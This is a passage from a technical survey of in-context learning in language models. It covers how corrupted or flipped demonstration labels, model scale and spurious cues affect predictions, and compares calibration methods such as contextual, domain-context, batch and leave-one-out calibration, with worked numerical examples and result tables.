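False labels can do harm even when they are inconsistent. Jiao and colleagues gave models problems in which a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication. A prompt might contain three examples that fit addition, "8 ? 6 = 14", "3 ? 5 = 8" and "9 ? 4 = 13". It would also contain one corrupted example that fits subtraction, "7 ? 2 = 5". The model then has to solve "6 ? 3". A second task used invented words for colours and objects.

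Across four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, one corrupted demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. The drop persisted even when seven of eight demonstrations supported the right rule. In Qwen3-4B, the corrupted operator accounted for 81% of the arithmetic answers that changed from right to wrong, compared with the 50% expected from a random choice between the two wrong operators.

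One bad example would barely change an ideal learner's conclusion. If 90% of examples follow the rule, as assumed earlier, three demonstrations against one give odds of 9², or 81 to 1, in favor of the rule that most of them follow. Seven against one give odds of more than 500,000 to 1.

Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the residual stream to detect each rule, and found signs of both from the early and middle layers onward. The logit lens showed that the model favoured particular operators only in the late layers. When they asked a model to name the operator, its final layer gave the correct one a probability of 53% if all four demonstrations agreed. With one corrupted demonstration, the correct operator got 39% and the corrupted operator 22%.

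The corrupted rule therefore received 36% of the two rules' combined probability, while 25% of the demonstrations followed it. This is closer to weighting each rule by its share of the demonstrations than to treating each demonstration as independent evidence. A lookup that divides a fixed amount of attention among earlier examples would tend to produce a similar result, because a single conflicting example would keep its share of the attention.

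Jiao and colleagues link the failure to two groups of attention heads. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in the early and middle layers, attend heavily to certain positions and change their output sharply when the example there is corrupted. "Susceptible heads", in the late layers, reduce their support for the right operator when one example contradicts it. Disabling five to ten heads from one group improved accuracy by up to 11% in Llama-3.2-3B and 10% in Qwen3-0.6B, but never by more than 2% in Qwen3-4B. These gains are relative, so an 11% improvement would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 67%. The heads seem to contribute to the failure, but only slightly in some models.

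### Do larger models read the demonstrations more strongly?

Wei and colleagues found that larger models follow flipped labels more readily. Gao and Gao looked for the cause in four base models of the Qwen3 family. Each prompt had twelve demonstrations and appeared once with ordinary label words, such as "animal" and "food", and once with those words exchanged. For Qwen3-8B, the average margin was 6.74 nats with ordinary labels and 1.05 with exchanged ones. Since the first is *R* + *P* and the second is *R* − *P*,

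R = (6.74 + 1.05) / 2 = 3.90

P = (6.74 − 1.05) / 2 = 2.85

The demonstrations contribute 3.90 nats and the meaning of the words contributes 2.85. When the two conflict, the demonstrations outweigh the meaning by 1.05 nats, or odds of 2.9 to 1.

| Model | Ordinary labels | Flipped labels | Demonstrations (*R*) | Word meaning (*P*) | *P*/*R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
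| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 0.73 |

The demonstrations' influence grows 3.6-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the influence of word meaning grows 2.6-fold. The two are almost equal in the smallest model. All four sizes have readers, brakes and a working gate, so the ability to follow flipped labels can appear without any new component.

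The margin with "foo" and "bar" as labels also rose, from 0.32 nats in the smallest model to 2.43 in the largest, so the demonstrations gained influence even where word meaning played no part. Some of this increase may come from larger models classifying the query more confidently, which would make them predict the matching label more confidently too. But that should also raise *P*, so it does not by itself explain why the ratio changes.

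Gao and Gao suggest that the brakes also contribute by suppressing the meaning of the label words. Their summed effect rises from 1.73 nats at 0.6 billion parameters to 4.03 at 8 billion, and the flipped-label margin rises with it. But the readers' summed effect also rises with each increase in model size, from 2.08 to 5.94, and four models are too few to separate the two causes. Gao and Gao also tested 288 heads in each of the two smaller models and 640 in each of the two larger ones, so the larger models' totals partly reflect a wider search.

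Size does not guarantee a working lookup. Gao and Gao found that OLMo-2 1B, trained on 4 trillion tokens, never developed readers that match by class. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B has them, so the training data or procedure must also matter.

Instruction tuning strengthened both influences by about the same factor. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, *R* was 7.30 and *P* was 6.75, a ratio of 0.92 compared with 0.88 in the base model. In Flan-PaLM, by contrast, tuning clearly shifted the balance towards word meaning. Gao and Gao conclude that tuning kept the circuit and added braking, because removing a group of middle-layer heads raised *P* by 4.9 nats in the tuned model and only about 2 in the base model. But *R* and *P* also grew by about the same 2.5 times, so the braking seems to have grown in proportion to them.

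Several of their predictions failed. They expected the brakes' total effect to grow with every increase in model size, but it fell from 3.76 nats at 4 billion parameters to 3.27 at 8 billion. They also wrongly expected instruction tuning to raise *P* and leave *R* unchanged, and fine-tuning on prompts with many demonstrations to strengthen the brakes. The main results cover two classes, short texts, up to twelve demonstrations and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so it is an open question whether the trend continues in much larger models.

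### Do larger models use more features?

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) propose a different explanation in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*. In their theory, a small model can use only the most important features of its input, while a larger model also uses minor ones. The extra features help when the task depends on them, but otherwise they make the model more sensitive to noise.

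Shi and colleagues' first proof concerns linear regression, where the label is a weighted sum of features plus random noise. The model is a single attention layer without the usual softmax, and its size is its rank *r*, the number of independent feature directions it can use. They prove that the best model of rank *r* keeps the *r* directions that vary most across inputs and ignores the others. They compare the high-variance directions to words such as "positive" and "negative", and the low-variance ones to words such as "even" and "just".

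Suppose the true label depends only on features that the smaller model already covers. A larger model of rank *r*′ then has a higher expected squared error, by

extra error = (1/M) · (V + σ²) · Σᵢ [ Nλᵢ / ((N + 1)λᵢ + T) ]²

The sum runs over the additional directions, from *r* + 1 to *r*′. *M* is the number of demonstrations, *V* is the variance of the true signal, and σ² is the variance of the label noise. *N* is the number of examples in each pretraining prompt, λᵢ is the variance of feature *i*, and *T* is the total variance of all the features. If the pretraining prompts are long enough, each term in the sum is close to 1, which leaves

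extra error ≈ (r′ − r) · (V + σ²) / M

With 16 demonstrations, *V* = 1 and σ² = 0.25, going from 4 directions to 12 adds 8 × 1.25 / 16, or 0.625, to the error. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves this increase. The added error arises because an irrelevant feature often correlates with the label by chance in a small sample, and the larger model uses that correlation while the smaller one cannot.

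A larger model can still perform better. If the label depends on minor features, the smaller model makes an error by missing them, and this error shrinks as rank increases. The larger model does better when the additional directions carry more signal than noise.

The second proof covers a task that a linear rule cannot solve, in which the label depends on whether two hidden features have the same sign. Model size here means the number of attention heads. Suppose *k* of *d* features are important, where *k* = 2^a and *d* = 2^b. Under the theorem's conditions, the smaller model covers only the important features, while the larger one covers all *d* features. Both capture the signal, but the expected squared magnitude of the noise reaching the smaller model is (*a* + 1)/(*b* + 1) of that reaching the larger one. With two important features out of eight, the ratio is 2/4, or one half.

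The proof assumes that each pretraining prompt has unlimited examples, that training is optimal, and that only a small share of pretraining tasks use the less important features. Shi and colleagues also say that for the difference in robustness to appear, the larger model must have learned unhelpful features in pretraining and the prompt must contain noise that activates them.

To support the theory, they tested Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters on five tasks with 16 demonstrations. As they flipped more of the labels, the larger models' accuracy started higher and fell faster, while the small models' accuracy changed little. However, the regression model cannot explain this difference when every label is flipped. Its prediction is proportional to the demonstrated labels, so reversing all of them reverses the prediction at any rank. The regression model also doesn't represent the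 ordinary meaning of a label such as "Positive", which could keep a small language model from following the reversed labels. The theory applies better to scattered mistakes and chance patterns than to a consistent reversal.

A second experiment tests spurious cues more directly. Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to film reviews and measured attention in the final layer of two Llama 2 models. The 13-billion-parameter model attended mainly to the review, while the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both the review and the added sentence. The result fits the theory, but the experiment compares only two models, and attention to a sentence does not show that the sentence changed the answer.

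### What would each explanation predict for planted cues?

Neither Gao and Gao nor Shi and colleagues tested a cue like the word "water" at the end of every positive review. Their explanations can cover that case with some further assumptions.

Take an anti-shortcut test with ordinary label words. The meaning of the words supports the correct answer, while the lookup can match the query to the demonstrations by its content or by the cue. If a share *c* of the lookup's strength follows the cue and the rest follows the content, the margin in favour of the correct answer is

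P + (1 − c)R − cR = P + (1 − 2c)R

Suppose *c* is one half. The two parts of the lookup cancel and only *P* remains, which is 1.10 nats for Qwen3-0.6B and 2.85 for Qwen3-8B. The larger model is then harder to mislead. If the lookup follows the cue alone, the margin is about 0.03 for the smaller model and −1.05 for the larger one, which now gets the answer wrong. The lines cross when *c* is about 0.8. So if larger models read the demonstrations more strongly, they become more vulnerable only to a cue that dominates the lookup. (This assumes that *c* is the same at both sizes, which nobody has measured.)

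If Shi and colleagues are right, the type of cue matters more. Small and large models can both detect a conspicuous cue, such as a whole added sentence, so it should affect them similarly. A faint cue, such as a slight difference in style, should mislead only models large enough to represent it. Adding demonstrations would weaken a chance correlation but not a planted one, since a planted cue also appears with the label in every new example.

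Invented label words would help separate the explanations. They have no relevant meaning, so *P* is close to zero and the margin is about (1 − 2*c*)*R*. A stronger lookup would then make the model more confident in its answer without changing the answer. If larger models still made more errors with these labels, *c* must increase with model size, which would happen if larger models detected cues that smaller ones missed.

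The existing tests use ordinary labels and give only weak evidence about which explanation is right. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the largest OPT model lost clearly more performance on average than the others only when the cue was a single word, not a conspicuous sentence. That fits the idea that larger models use more features, but the evidence comes from one model. Both explanations could be true. A lookup can use only the features that the model represents, and a larger model may represent more features and also copy the matching labels more strongly.

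## What do calibration fixes repair, and what do they leave?

In research on in-context learning, calibration means correcting a model's label probabilities for a bias that doesn't depend on the input. (In statistics, the word usually means matching a model's confidence to its accuracy.) If label counts, demonstration order and common label words shift every prediction in the same direction by the same amount, measuring that shift and subtracting it should restore the lost accuracy. Calibration methods differ mainly in how they measure the shift.

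### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues measured it with an input that has no content. Their method, contextual calibration, works as follows:

1. Keep the demonstrations and the format, but put a string such as "N/A" where the query would go.
2. Record the probability of each label, *p*₀(*y*).
3. For every real query, divide each label's probability by the recorded one and choose the label with the highest result:

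ŷ = argmax_y p(y | x) / p₀(y)

In the two-shot film review prompt, "N/A" scores 0.618 for "Positive" and 0.382 for "Negative". Suppose a review scores 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative". Dividing each score by the "N/A" score for the same label gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.971 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.047 for "Negative", so the answer changes from "Positive" to "Negative". With two labels, the method moves the cut-off for "Positive" from 0.50 to the "Positive" score for "N/A", here 0.618.

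The table shows some of the results for GPT-3. AGNews is a set of news stories on four topics, and RTE is the sentence-inference test described earlier.

| Model and dataset | Demonstrations | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175B, AGNews | 0 | 43.9% | 73.9% |
| 175B, AGNews | 4 | 61.0% | 85.9% |
| 2.7B, DBPedia | 1 | 25.9% | 61.6% |
| 2.7B, SST-2 | 8 | 54.0% | 82.0% |
| 175B, SST-2 | 8 | 95.6% | 95.3% |
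| 175B, RTE | 8 | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Contextual calibration often made accuracy steadier as well as higher. On AGNews with four demonstrations, the standard deviation of accuracy across sets of demonstrations fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. But it rose slightly for the smallest GPT-3 on a question classification task, from 11.5 to 13.2.

Zhao and colleagues also used labelled data to find the best possible correction of this form for AGNews. Contextual calibration came close to it without any labels, so on that dataset the model's outputs for "N/A" and similar strings gave a good estimate of its bias toward certain answers.

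### Is "N/A" neutral?

The correction depends on which string stands in for an empty input. Zhao and colleagues compared several such strings on SST-2 with one demonstration and on AGNews with none.

| Input used to measure the push | SST-2 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.5% | 48.5% |
| "the" | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| "abc" | 77.5% | 57.3% |
| "N/A" | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| "the man." | 79.4% | 62.0% |
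| A string of random letters | 79.3% | 64.5% |
| Average of "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string | 79.0% | 66.5% |

Every string improved on the uncorrected model, but the choice of string changed results by up to 10 points on SST-2 and 9 on AGNews. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found that one reason is that, on sentiment tasks, models associate "N/A" with one class more than the other. Calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" therefore left it slightly too likely to answer "positive". Longer strings of "N/A" made this bias worse, while random English words did not.

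They also identified a bias that neither kind of string reveals, because it comes from the subject matter of the task. In a set of tweets that people had marked as hateful or neutral, the two classes are nearly balanced. GPT-J showed no preference between "hate" and "neutral" when the input was random English words. When the input was random words from the tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05. Words that are common in these tweets evidently raise the model's probability for "hate" whether or not a particular tweet is hateful.

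Their method, domain-context calibration, therefore builds its content-free inputs from the task's own vocabulary. It draws random words from the unlabelled texts until it has a string of average length, repeats this 20 times, and averages the label probabilities:

p̄(y) = (1/20) Σⱼ p(y | random textⱼ)

It then divides each label's probability by *p̄*(*y*), just as contextual calibration divides by *p*₀(*y*). If a tweet's probability for "hate" is 0.90, the adjusted scores are 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.95 for "hate" and 0.10/0.05 = 2.0 for "neutral", so the model predicts "hate" only when the original probability for that label is above 0.95.

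The next table gives the average macro-F1 on three sets of tweets with a strong bias of this kind (hate, irony and offensive language).

| Model and demonstrations | No correction | Contextual | Domain-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 0 | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J, 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3 175B, 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| text-davinci-002, 8 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 71.9 |

Fei and colleagues report average gains of 20% for GPT-J over 24 datasets and 18% for GPT-3 over a subset. On the tweets, neither more demonstrations nor a larger GPT-3 reliably raised the uncorrected scores. Replacing the labels "hate" and "neutral" with "X" and "Y" removed the bias caused by the subject matter, but GPT-J scored highest on the hate-speech task with the original labels and the correction.

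### Batch calibration

Tasks with two texts per input, such as judging whether a sentence answers a question, cause a different problem. If "N/A" replaces both texts, they become identical, and a model may reasonably take that as a match. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Batch Calibration* that contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a smaller version of Google's PaLM 2, from 81.2% to 56.9% on QNLI, one such task. Domain-context calibration lowered it to 65.6%. They suspect that its random words can also form accidental relations with each other and with the demonstrations.

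Their own method, batch calibration, uses real inputs instead of artificial ones. It averages the model's score for each label over a batch of *M* unlabelled inputs and subtracts the average:

ŷ(x) = argmax_y [ s(y | x) − (1/M) Σᵢ s(y | xᵢ) ]

Here *s* is the log probability of the label. With two labels, the method subtracts the batch's average log-odds from each input's log-odds and predicts "Positive" when the result is above zero. About ten unlabelled inputs were enough for good results, and the average can be updated as new inputs arrive.

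The table shows accuracy with one demonstration per class. MRPC and QQP ask whether two sentences or two questions mean the same thing.

| Model and task | No correction | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, QNLI | 81.2% | 56.9% | 65.6% | 82.5% |
| PaLM 2-S, average of 13 tasks | 66.2% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 74.4% |
| PaLM 2-L, average of 13 tasks | 75.2% | 77.8% | 76.9% | 81.1% |
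| PaLM 2-L, MRPC | 73.2% | 72.4% | 68.7% | 70.4% |
| PaLM 2-L, QQP | 82.6% | 81.2% | 78.3% | 79.6% |

Batch calibration had the best average for both models but lowered the larger model's accuracy on MRPC and QQP. It assumes that an unbiased model would have the same average score for every label, which is wrong when one class is more common. Suppose 90 of 100 reviews are positive and the model has no bias. It gives 45 positive reviews log-odds of 3 in favor of "Positive", the other 45 log-odds of 1, and the ten negative reviews log-odds of −2, so every prediction is right. The average is (45 × 3 + 45 × 1 − 10 × 2)/100, or 1.6. Subtracting it moves half of the positive reviews to −0.6, so they are labeled "Negative" and accuracy falls to 55%.

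This may partly explain the losses on MRPC and QQP, where roughly two thirds of the pairs belong to one class. It cannot be the whole explanation, because batch calibration raised PaLM 2-S from 63.9% to 71.5% on the same QQP task. The smaller model presumably had a large bias, and the benefit of removing it outweighed the harm.

Zhou and colleagues offer a variant for users with some labelled data. It multiplies the average by a strength γ before subtracting it, and uses the γ that gives the best accuracy on the labelled inputs. In the 100-review example, γ = 0 would leave the correct predictions unchanged. On PaLM 2-S, the variant raised accuracy on MRPC from 68.6% to 74.3%, but the average over all 13 tasks rose by only a point. The variant used 128 labelled examples per class, far more than people usually have when they choose in-context learning.

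### Using the demonstrations themselves

In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) use the labelled demonstrations already in a few-shot prompt for a method called leave-one-out calibration. The method removes one demonstration from the prompt so that the model can't copy its label, has the model classify that demonstration's input using the others, and repeats this for each demonstration.

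Because the labels are known, the correction can account for unbalanced classes. If three of four demonstrations are good reviews, an unbiased model might give "Positive" a probability of 0.80 for each good review and 0.20 for the bad one. The plain average is (3 × 0.80 + 0.20)/4 = 0.65, which looks like a bias towards "Positive". Reif and Schwartz average within each class first and then across the classes, which gives (0.80 + 0.20)/2 = 0.50, so their method makes no correction.

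*Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* (2024) has a similar procedure but a different target. Its "demonstration shortcut" is the tendency to answer from what words ordinarily mean instead of learning the mapping in the prompt. To measure it, the method strips each demonstration's input of context, keeping only the words and their individual meanings. It records the model's label probabilities given the remaining demonstrations, and averages them over all *K*:

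p̄(y) = (1/K) Σᵢ p( y | words of xᵢ, demonstrations other than i )

The method, called In-Context Calibration, estimates what the model would answer from vocabulary alone. Its estimate is better than the one from "N/A" because it uses words from the prompt's examples.

However, one average for the whole prompt can capture only the part of this reliance that is the same for every input. When the labels are flipped, the ordinary meaning of the words still biases the model towards "Positive" for good reviews and "Negative" for bad ones. In a balanced set, these biases cancel in the average, so subtracting the average doesn't remove them. A single correction can help when vocabulary biases a model towards one label overall, as in the hate-speech task, but it can't make a model adopt a reversed rule.

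### Labels of several tokens

Most of these methods treat a label as a single token. Many labels are longer, such as "very negative" or "card delivery estimate". A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each extra token lowers it. Taking the geometric mean removes this length penalty but creates another bias, because the later tokens of a label are often nearly certain once the first has appeared.

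In an example with invented numbers, a model sorts questions by topic and gives the single-token label "Sports" a probability of 0.10. The three tokens of "Business & Finance" get 0.05, 0.90 and 0.95, which have a product of 0.043 and a geometric mean of 0.35. Length normalisation uses the geometric mean, so "Business & Finance" wins even though its first token was only half as likely as "Sports".

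Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, add a second step, which is to divide by the same quantity for content-free inputs. They call the result normalised contextual calibration. For a label with tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the score is

score(y | x) = [ Πᵢ p(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ]^(1/n) / baseline(y)

If "N/A" gives "Sports" a probability of 0.05 and the three tokens of "Business & Finance" 0.03, 0.90 and 0.95, the baselines are 0.05 and 0.29. Dividing by these baselines gives scores of 2.0 for "Sports" and 1.2 for "Business & Finance", so "Sports" is chosen. The division cancels the effect of the later tokens, which were as predictable after "N/A" as after the real input.

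On eight datasets with five demonstrations, the average F1 of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 54.2 to 63.5, while length normalisation alone gave 54.7. The gain on Banking77, which has 77 labels, was 22 points. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B also gained 8 points on average. Contextual calibration of the whole label without length normalisation scored only 15.4 with the 8B model and nearly zero on several datasets, because long labels have tiny content-free probabilities and dividing by these gives them a huge advantage.

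The method lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 from 83.8 to 78.0 on AGNews and from 42.3 to 38.2 on reviews with five grades of sentiment. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain that five demonstrations already show every label in these two tasks, so the model needs no further correction. That explanation doesn't account for the 70-billion-parameter model's loss of nearly 5 points on a set of Yahoo questions, where five demonstrations cannot cover all ten topics.

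### How should researchers measure what remains?

Researchers have mostly judged calibration by whether accuracy rises. Reif and Schwartz point out that accuracy can rise while much of the bias remains, and they use two direct measures. The first compares the model's average label probabilities with an even split over the label set *Y*:

BiasScore = ½ Σ_y | p̂(y) − 1/|Y| |

They average within each true class first, so unbalanced data do not count as bias. The second is the relative standard deviation (RSD) of accuracy across the classes:

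RSD = √[ (1/|Y|) Σᵢ (accᵢ − acc)² ] / acc

BiasScore and RSD can disagree. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on every input has a BiasScore of only 0.05. But it always answers "yes", so it gets every "yes" item right and every "no" item wrong. On a balanced set, its RSD is 0.50/0.50, or 1.

Reif and Schwartz applied both measures to ten models from the Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon families, on 279 tasks. With two or fewer demonstrations, the Llama-2 models had an average RSD of at least 0.6, and the base models were around 0.9. Eight demonstrations reduced it to about 0.4, and adding more lowered it little further. An RSD of 0.4 is still large, since on a balanced two-class task with 70% overall accuracy it would mean 98% accuracy on one class and 42% on the other. Labels with no meaning of their own, such as "A" and "B", usually reduced the bias but did not remove it.

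Contextual calibration helped little or not at all, and it made the bias substantially worse for instruction-tuned models. Domain-context calibration helped when there were few demonstrations but mostly failed on instruction-tuned models with eight or more. Reif and Schwartz suspect that instruction-tuned models respond oddly to the placeholders and jumbled words these methods use because such inputs were rare in training. Leave-one-out calibration, which uses ordinary text, worked better than both with 8 or 16 demonstrations.

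Leave-one-out calibration also nearly matched the accuracy of fine-tuning a small set of added weights on 16 examples, and left less bias by either measure. Fine-tuning reduced the differences in accuracy between classes but pushed the average probabilities further from an even split between classes. After leave-one-out calibration, accuracy still varied considerably between classes. The models had at most 40 billion parameters and are now old, so these figures probably overstate the bias in current models.

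### When a model gives every input the same label

In its extreme form, label bias makes a model give the same answer whatever the input. Such a model scores 50% on a balanced two-class test, which looks like guessing. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with 20 pairs of label words. Three were diffusion language models, which fill in blanks over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The other two were Llama-3 and Qwen3.5. With eight demonstrations in alternating order, all five models answered "circle" every time when the labels were "circle" and "square". None of them collapsed to a single answer when the labels were "strong" and "weak".

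They put the calibration methods into a common form. Let sep(*x*) be the log-odds of the first label word for input *x*. Every method then answers with the first label when

sep(x) > c

and the methods differ only in *c*. Contextual calibration uses the log-odds for content-free inputs, domain-context calibration uses those for random words from the task, and batch calibration uses the average over the test inputs. A fourth method, based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), uses the log-odds that the same query gets without demonstrations, so its *c* varies from query to query.

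Guo and Yuan applied calibration fixes to 86 combinations of model and label pair, each with eight demonstrations. Of these, 45 had collapsed, meaning that the model gave the same label for at least 80% of its answers.

| Method | Collapsed cases returned to balance, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Contextual | 16 |
| Domain-context | 16 |
| PMI | 4 |
| Batch | 45 |

The 45 out of 45 result is weak evidence of repair, because subtracting the average tends to put about half of the inputs on each side of zero even if the scores are pure noise. Accuracy is the better test, and it recovered in 36 of the 45 cases. In the other nine, the corrected scores no longer distinguished the two classes, so the model had lost the information and no threshold could restore it.

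Contextual calibration failed when "N/A" captured too little of the model's bias toward one label. Suppose the log-odds for the test inputs range from 4 to 8, with an average of 6, and "N/A" scores 3. Subtracting 3 leaves them between 1 and 5, so the model still gives every input the same label. Guo and Yuan divided the score of the content-free inputs by the average score of the test inputs, a ratio of 0.5 in this example. Among the worst collapses, contextual calibration repaired none of the 18 cases with a ratio below 0.55, but four of the five with a ratio of at least 0.8. For one diffusion model, a repair that worked with 16 demonstrations had failed by 24, because the bias from the demonstrations grew more than the correction did.

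The difference was greater with more classes. In a test on four news topics with seven models, batch calibration repaired 824 of 894 collapsed cases and contextual calibration only 49. Guo and Yuan tried length normalisation on 15 collapsed cases, and it repaired none. They report this as a result for normalised contextual calibration, but they describe only the normalisation step, not the division by a baseline, so the result may not apply to the full method.

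Results from a practical task are less favourable to batch calibration. *TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B and a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model on deciding whether five consecutive lines from a computer log showed a fault, as half of the samples did. The logs came from four sources, and there were three kinds of prompt: one without examples, one with two fixed examples, and one with the three most similar labelled samples that a search program found. The paper called a combination of model, log source and prompt degenerate if the model reported a fault in fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the samples.

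| Prompt | No correction | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Two fixed examples | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Three retrieved examples | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Total | 11 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Batch calibration left half of the combinations degenerate, which is surprising because it returned every collapsed case to balance in Guo and Yuan's test. Skewed scores are a possible cause. If 90 samples have log-odds of 1 and ten have log-odds of −9, the average is zero, so batch calibration changes nothing and the model still labels 90% of the samples as faulty. Using the median instead would avoid this, but it would force an even split whatever the true proportion of faults.

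Patel and colleagues conclude that a fixed correction of the label probabilities does not reproduce the benefit of retrieved examples, because those examples are specific to the query. This fits the results, but retrieval also gives the model much more information. Similar log entries often have the same label, so a model could do well just by copying the labels of the retrieved samples. Patel and colleagues excluded the query itself from the search but do not claim to have excluded near-duplicates.

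### Why can't calibration remove a planted cue?

A planted cue, such as the word "water" after every positive demonstration, pushes only the inputs that contain it. The earlier formula for the log-odds of "Positive" therefore needs another term:

sep(x) = e(x) + b + k·t(x)

As before, *e*(*x*) is the evidence in the review and *b* is the constant push. The cue has strength *k*, and *t*(*x*) is 1 if the review contains the cue and 0 otherwise. Suppose that good reviews have *e* = 2 and bad ones *e* = −2, with *b* = 0.75 and *k* = 5. At best, contextual calibration estimates *b* exactly and sets *c* = 0.75. If the four kinds of review (good or bad, with or without the cue) are equally common, batch calibration sets *c* to their average score, which is 3.25.

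| Review | Before correction | After contextual calibration | After batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, no cue | 2.75 | 2.00 | −0.50 (wrong) |
| Bad, no cue | −1.25 | −2.00 | −4.50 |
| Good, with cue | 7.75 | 7.00 | 4.50 |
| Bad, with cue | 3.75 (wrong) | 3.00 (wrong) | 0.50 (wrong) |

Contextual calibration removes *b* completely but still misclassifies the bad reviews that contain the cue. Batch calibration does worse because it subtracts the cue's average push of 2.5 from every review's score, so the good reviews without the cue are now labeled "Negative".

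No other threshold would do better on both groups. The difference between a bad review with the cue and a good one without it is

(e_bad + b + k) − (e_good + b) = k − (e_good − e_bad)

Both *b* and *c* cancel out of this difference, which is 5 − 4 = 1 in the example. When *k* exceeds the gap in evidence between good and bad reviews, the bad review ranks higher, so any cut-off that accepts the good one also accepts the bad one. If *k* is smaller than the gap, a cut-off can separate the two, but content-free inputs without the cue don't show where it is.

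More flexible boundaries have the same limitation if they use only the label probabilities. A bad review with the cue can have the same probabilities as a good review without it, and the correction must then give both the same label. This argument does not strictly apply to the PMI method, because its threshold depends on the query. But a stray word has little effect when no demonstration contains it, so subtracting the score without demonstrations would leave most of *k*. It would also remove the evidence that the model could already get from the review without demonstrations, which may be one reason the method repaired so few collapsed cases.

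A user who knows the cue can measure its effect by comparing "N/A" with "N/A water", then apply a separate correction to reviews that contain "water", but could also just delete the word. Cues that nobody has noticed, such as a difference in length or style between the classes, are harder to handle.

### Access to the label probabilities

All of these methods need the probability of every candidate label. Users who run an open model can read these probabilities directly, but many commercial interfaces do not provide them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that some return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, which may not include all the labels. Users can instead estimate the probabilities roughly by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. With 100 repetitions, an estimate of 62% has a standard error of about 5 points, and if the model always gives the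 same answer, the counts do not show how close the alternatives were.

Free-form answers have no fixed list of labels to correct, so Zhao and colleagues extended contextual calibration to short answers by adjusting only the first token. For the statement "Obama was born in", they measured the model's bias with "N/A was born in". Without demonstrations, this raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on such questions from 23.5% to 30.1%, but with four or eight demonstrations it did not help.

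Guo and Yuan applied the correction to the label words while diffusion models were generating their answers. Of the 96 cases, some of which had not collapsed, it cleanly repaired only four, and it pushed at least one healthy case too far the other way. Dividing by a baseline may do harm when the answers are whole sentences. A fluent sentence is fairly probable whatever the input, so Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense expect the correction to penalise fluency rather than bias.

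## Do reasoning and further training reduce reliance on cues?

Calibration corrects label probabilities that the model has already computed and leaves most planted cues in place. To change how the model reaches its answer, a user can ask it to reason in writing first, or a developer can train it further on data in which the cue doesn't help.

### Reasoning before answering

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured the effect of reasoning on one simple cue, the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. They ran the MMLU exam four times, with the correct option at A for every question, then at B, C and D. A model that judges the options by their content should score the same each time. The position gap is the difference between its best and worst scores:

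Δ = maxₖ acc(correct option at k) − minₖ acc(correct option at k)

Two of the four prompts asked for the answer directly, one with no demonstrations and one with five. The other two asked the model to reason step by step first. The table gives the gap in percentage points, measured with every model's separate "thinking" mode switched off.

| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Reasoning, no examples | Reasoning, five examples |
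|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Demonstrations without reasoning made the accuracy gap much wider for three models. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct option moved from A to B. In their analysis, Li and colleagues suggest that the five examples may have had an uneven mix of answer letters, which would make this majority-label bias, but in their conclusion they attribute the gap to an even mix. The experiment supports neither explanation because they never varied the letters.

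Reasoning reduced the gap for most models. With five examples, the average gap over the eight models fell from 14.5 points to 2.9, and without examples it fell from 8.0 to 3.5. GPT-5.2 was an exception. When the five examples contained reasoning, its gap rose from 2.2 points to 8.1, the largest of any model in that setting, although Li and colleagues describe the bias there as consistently low.

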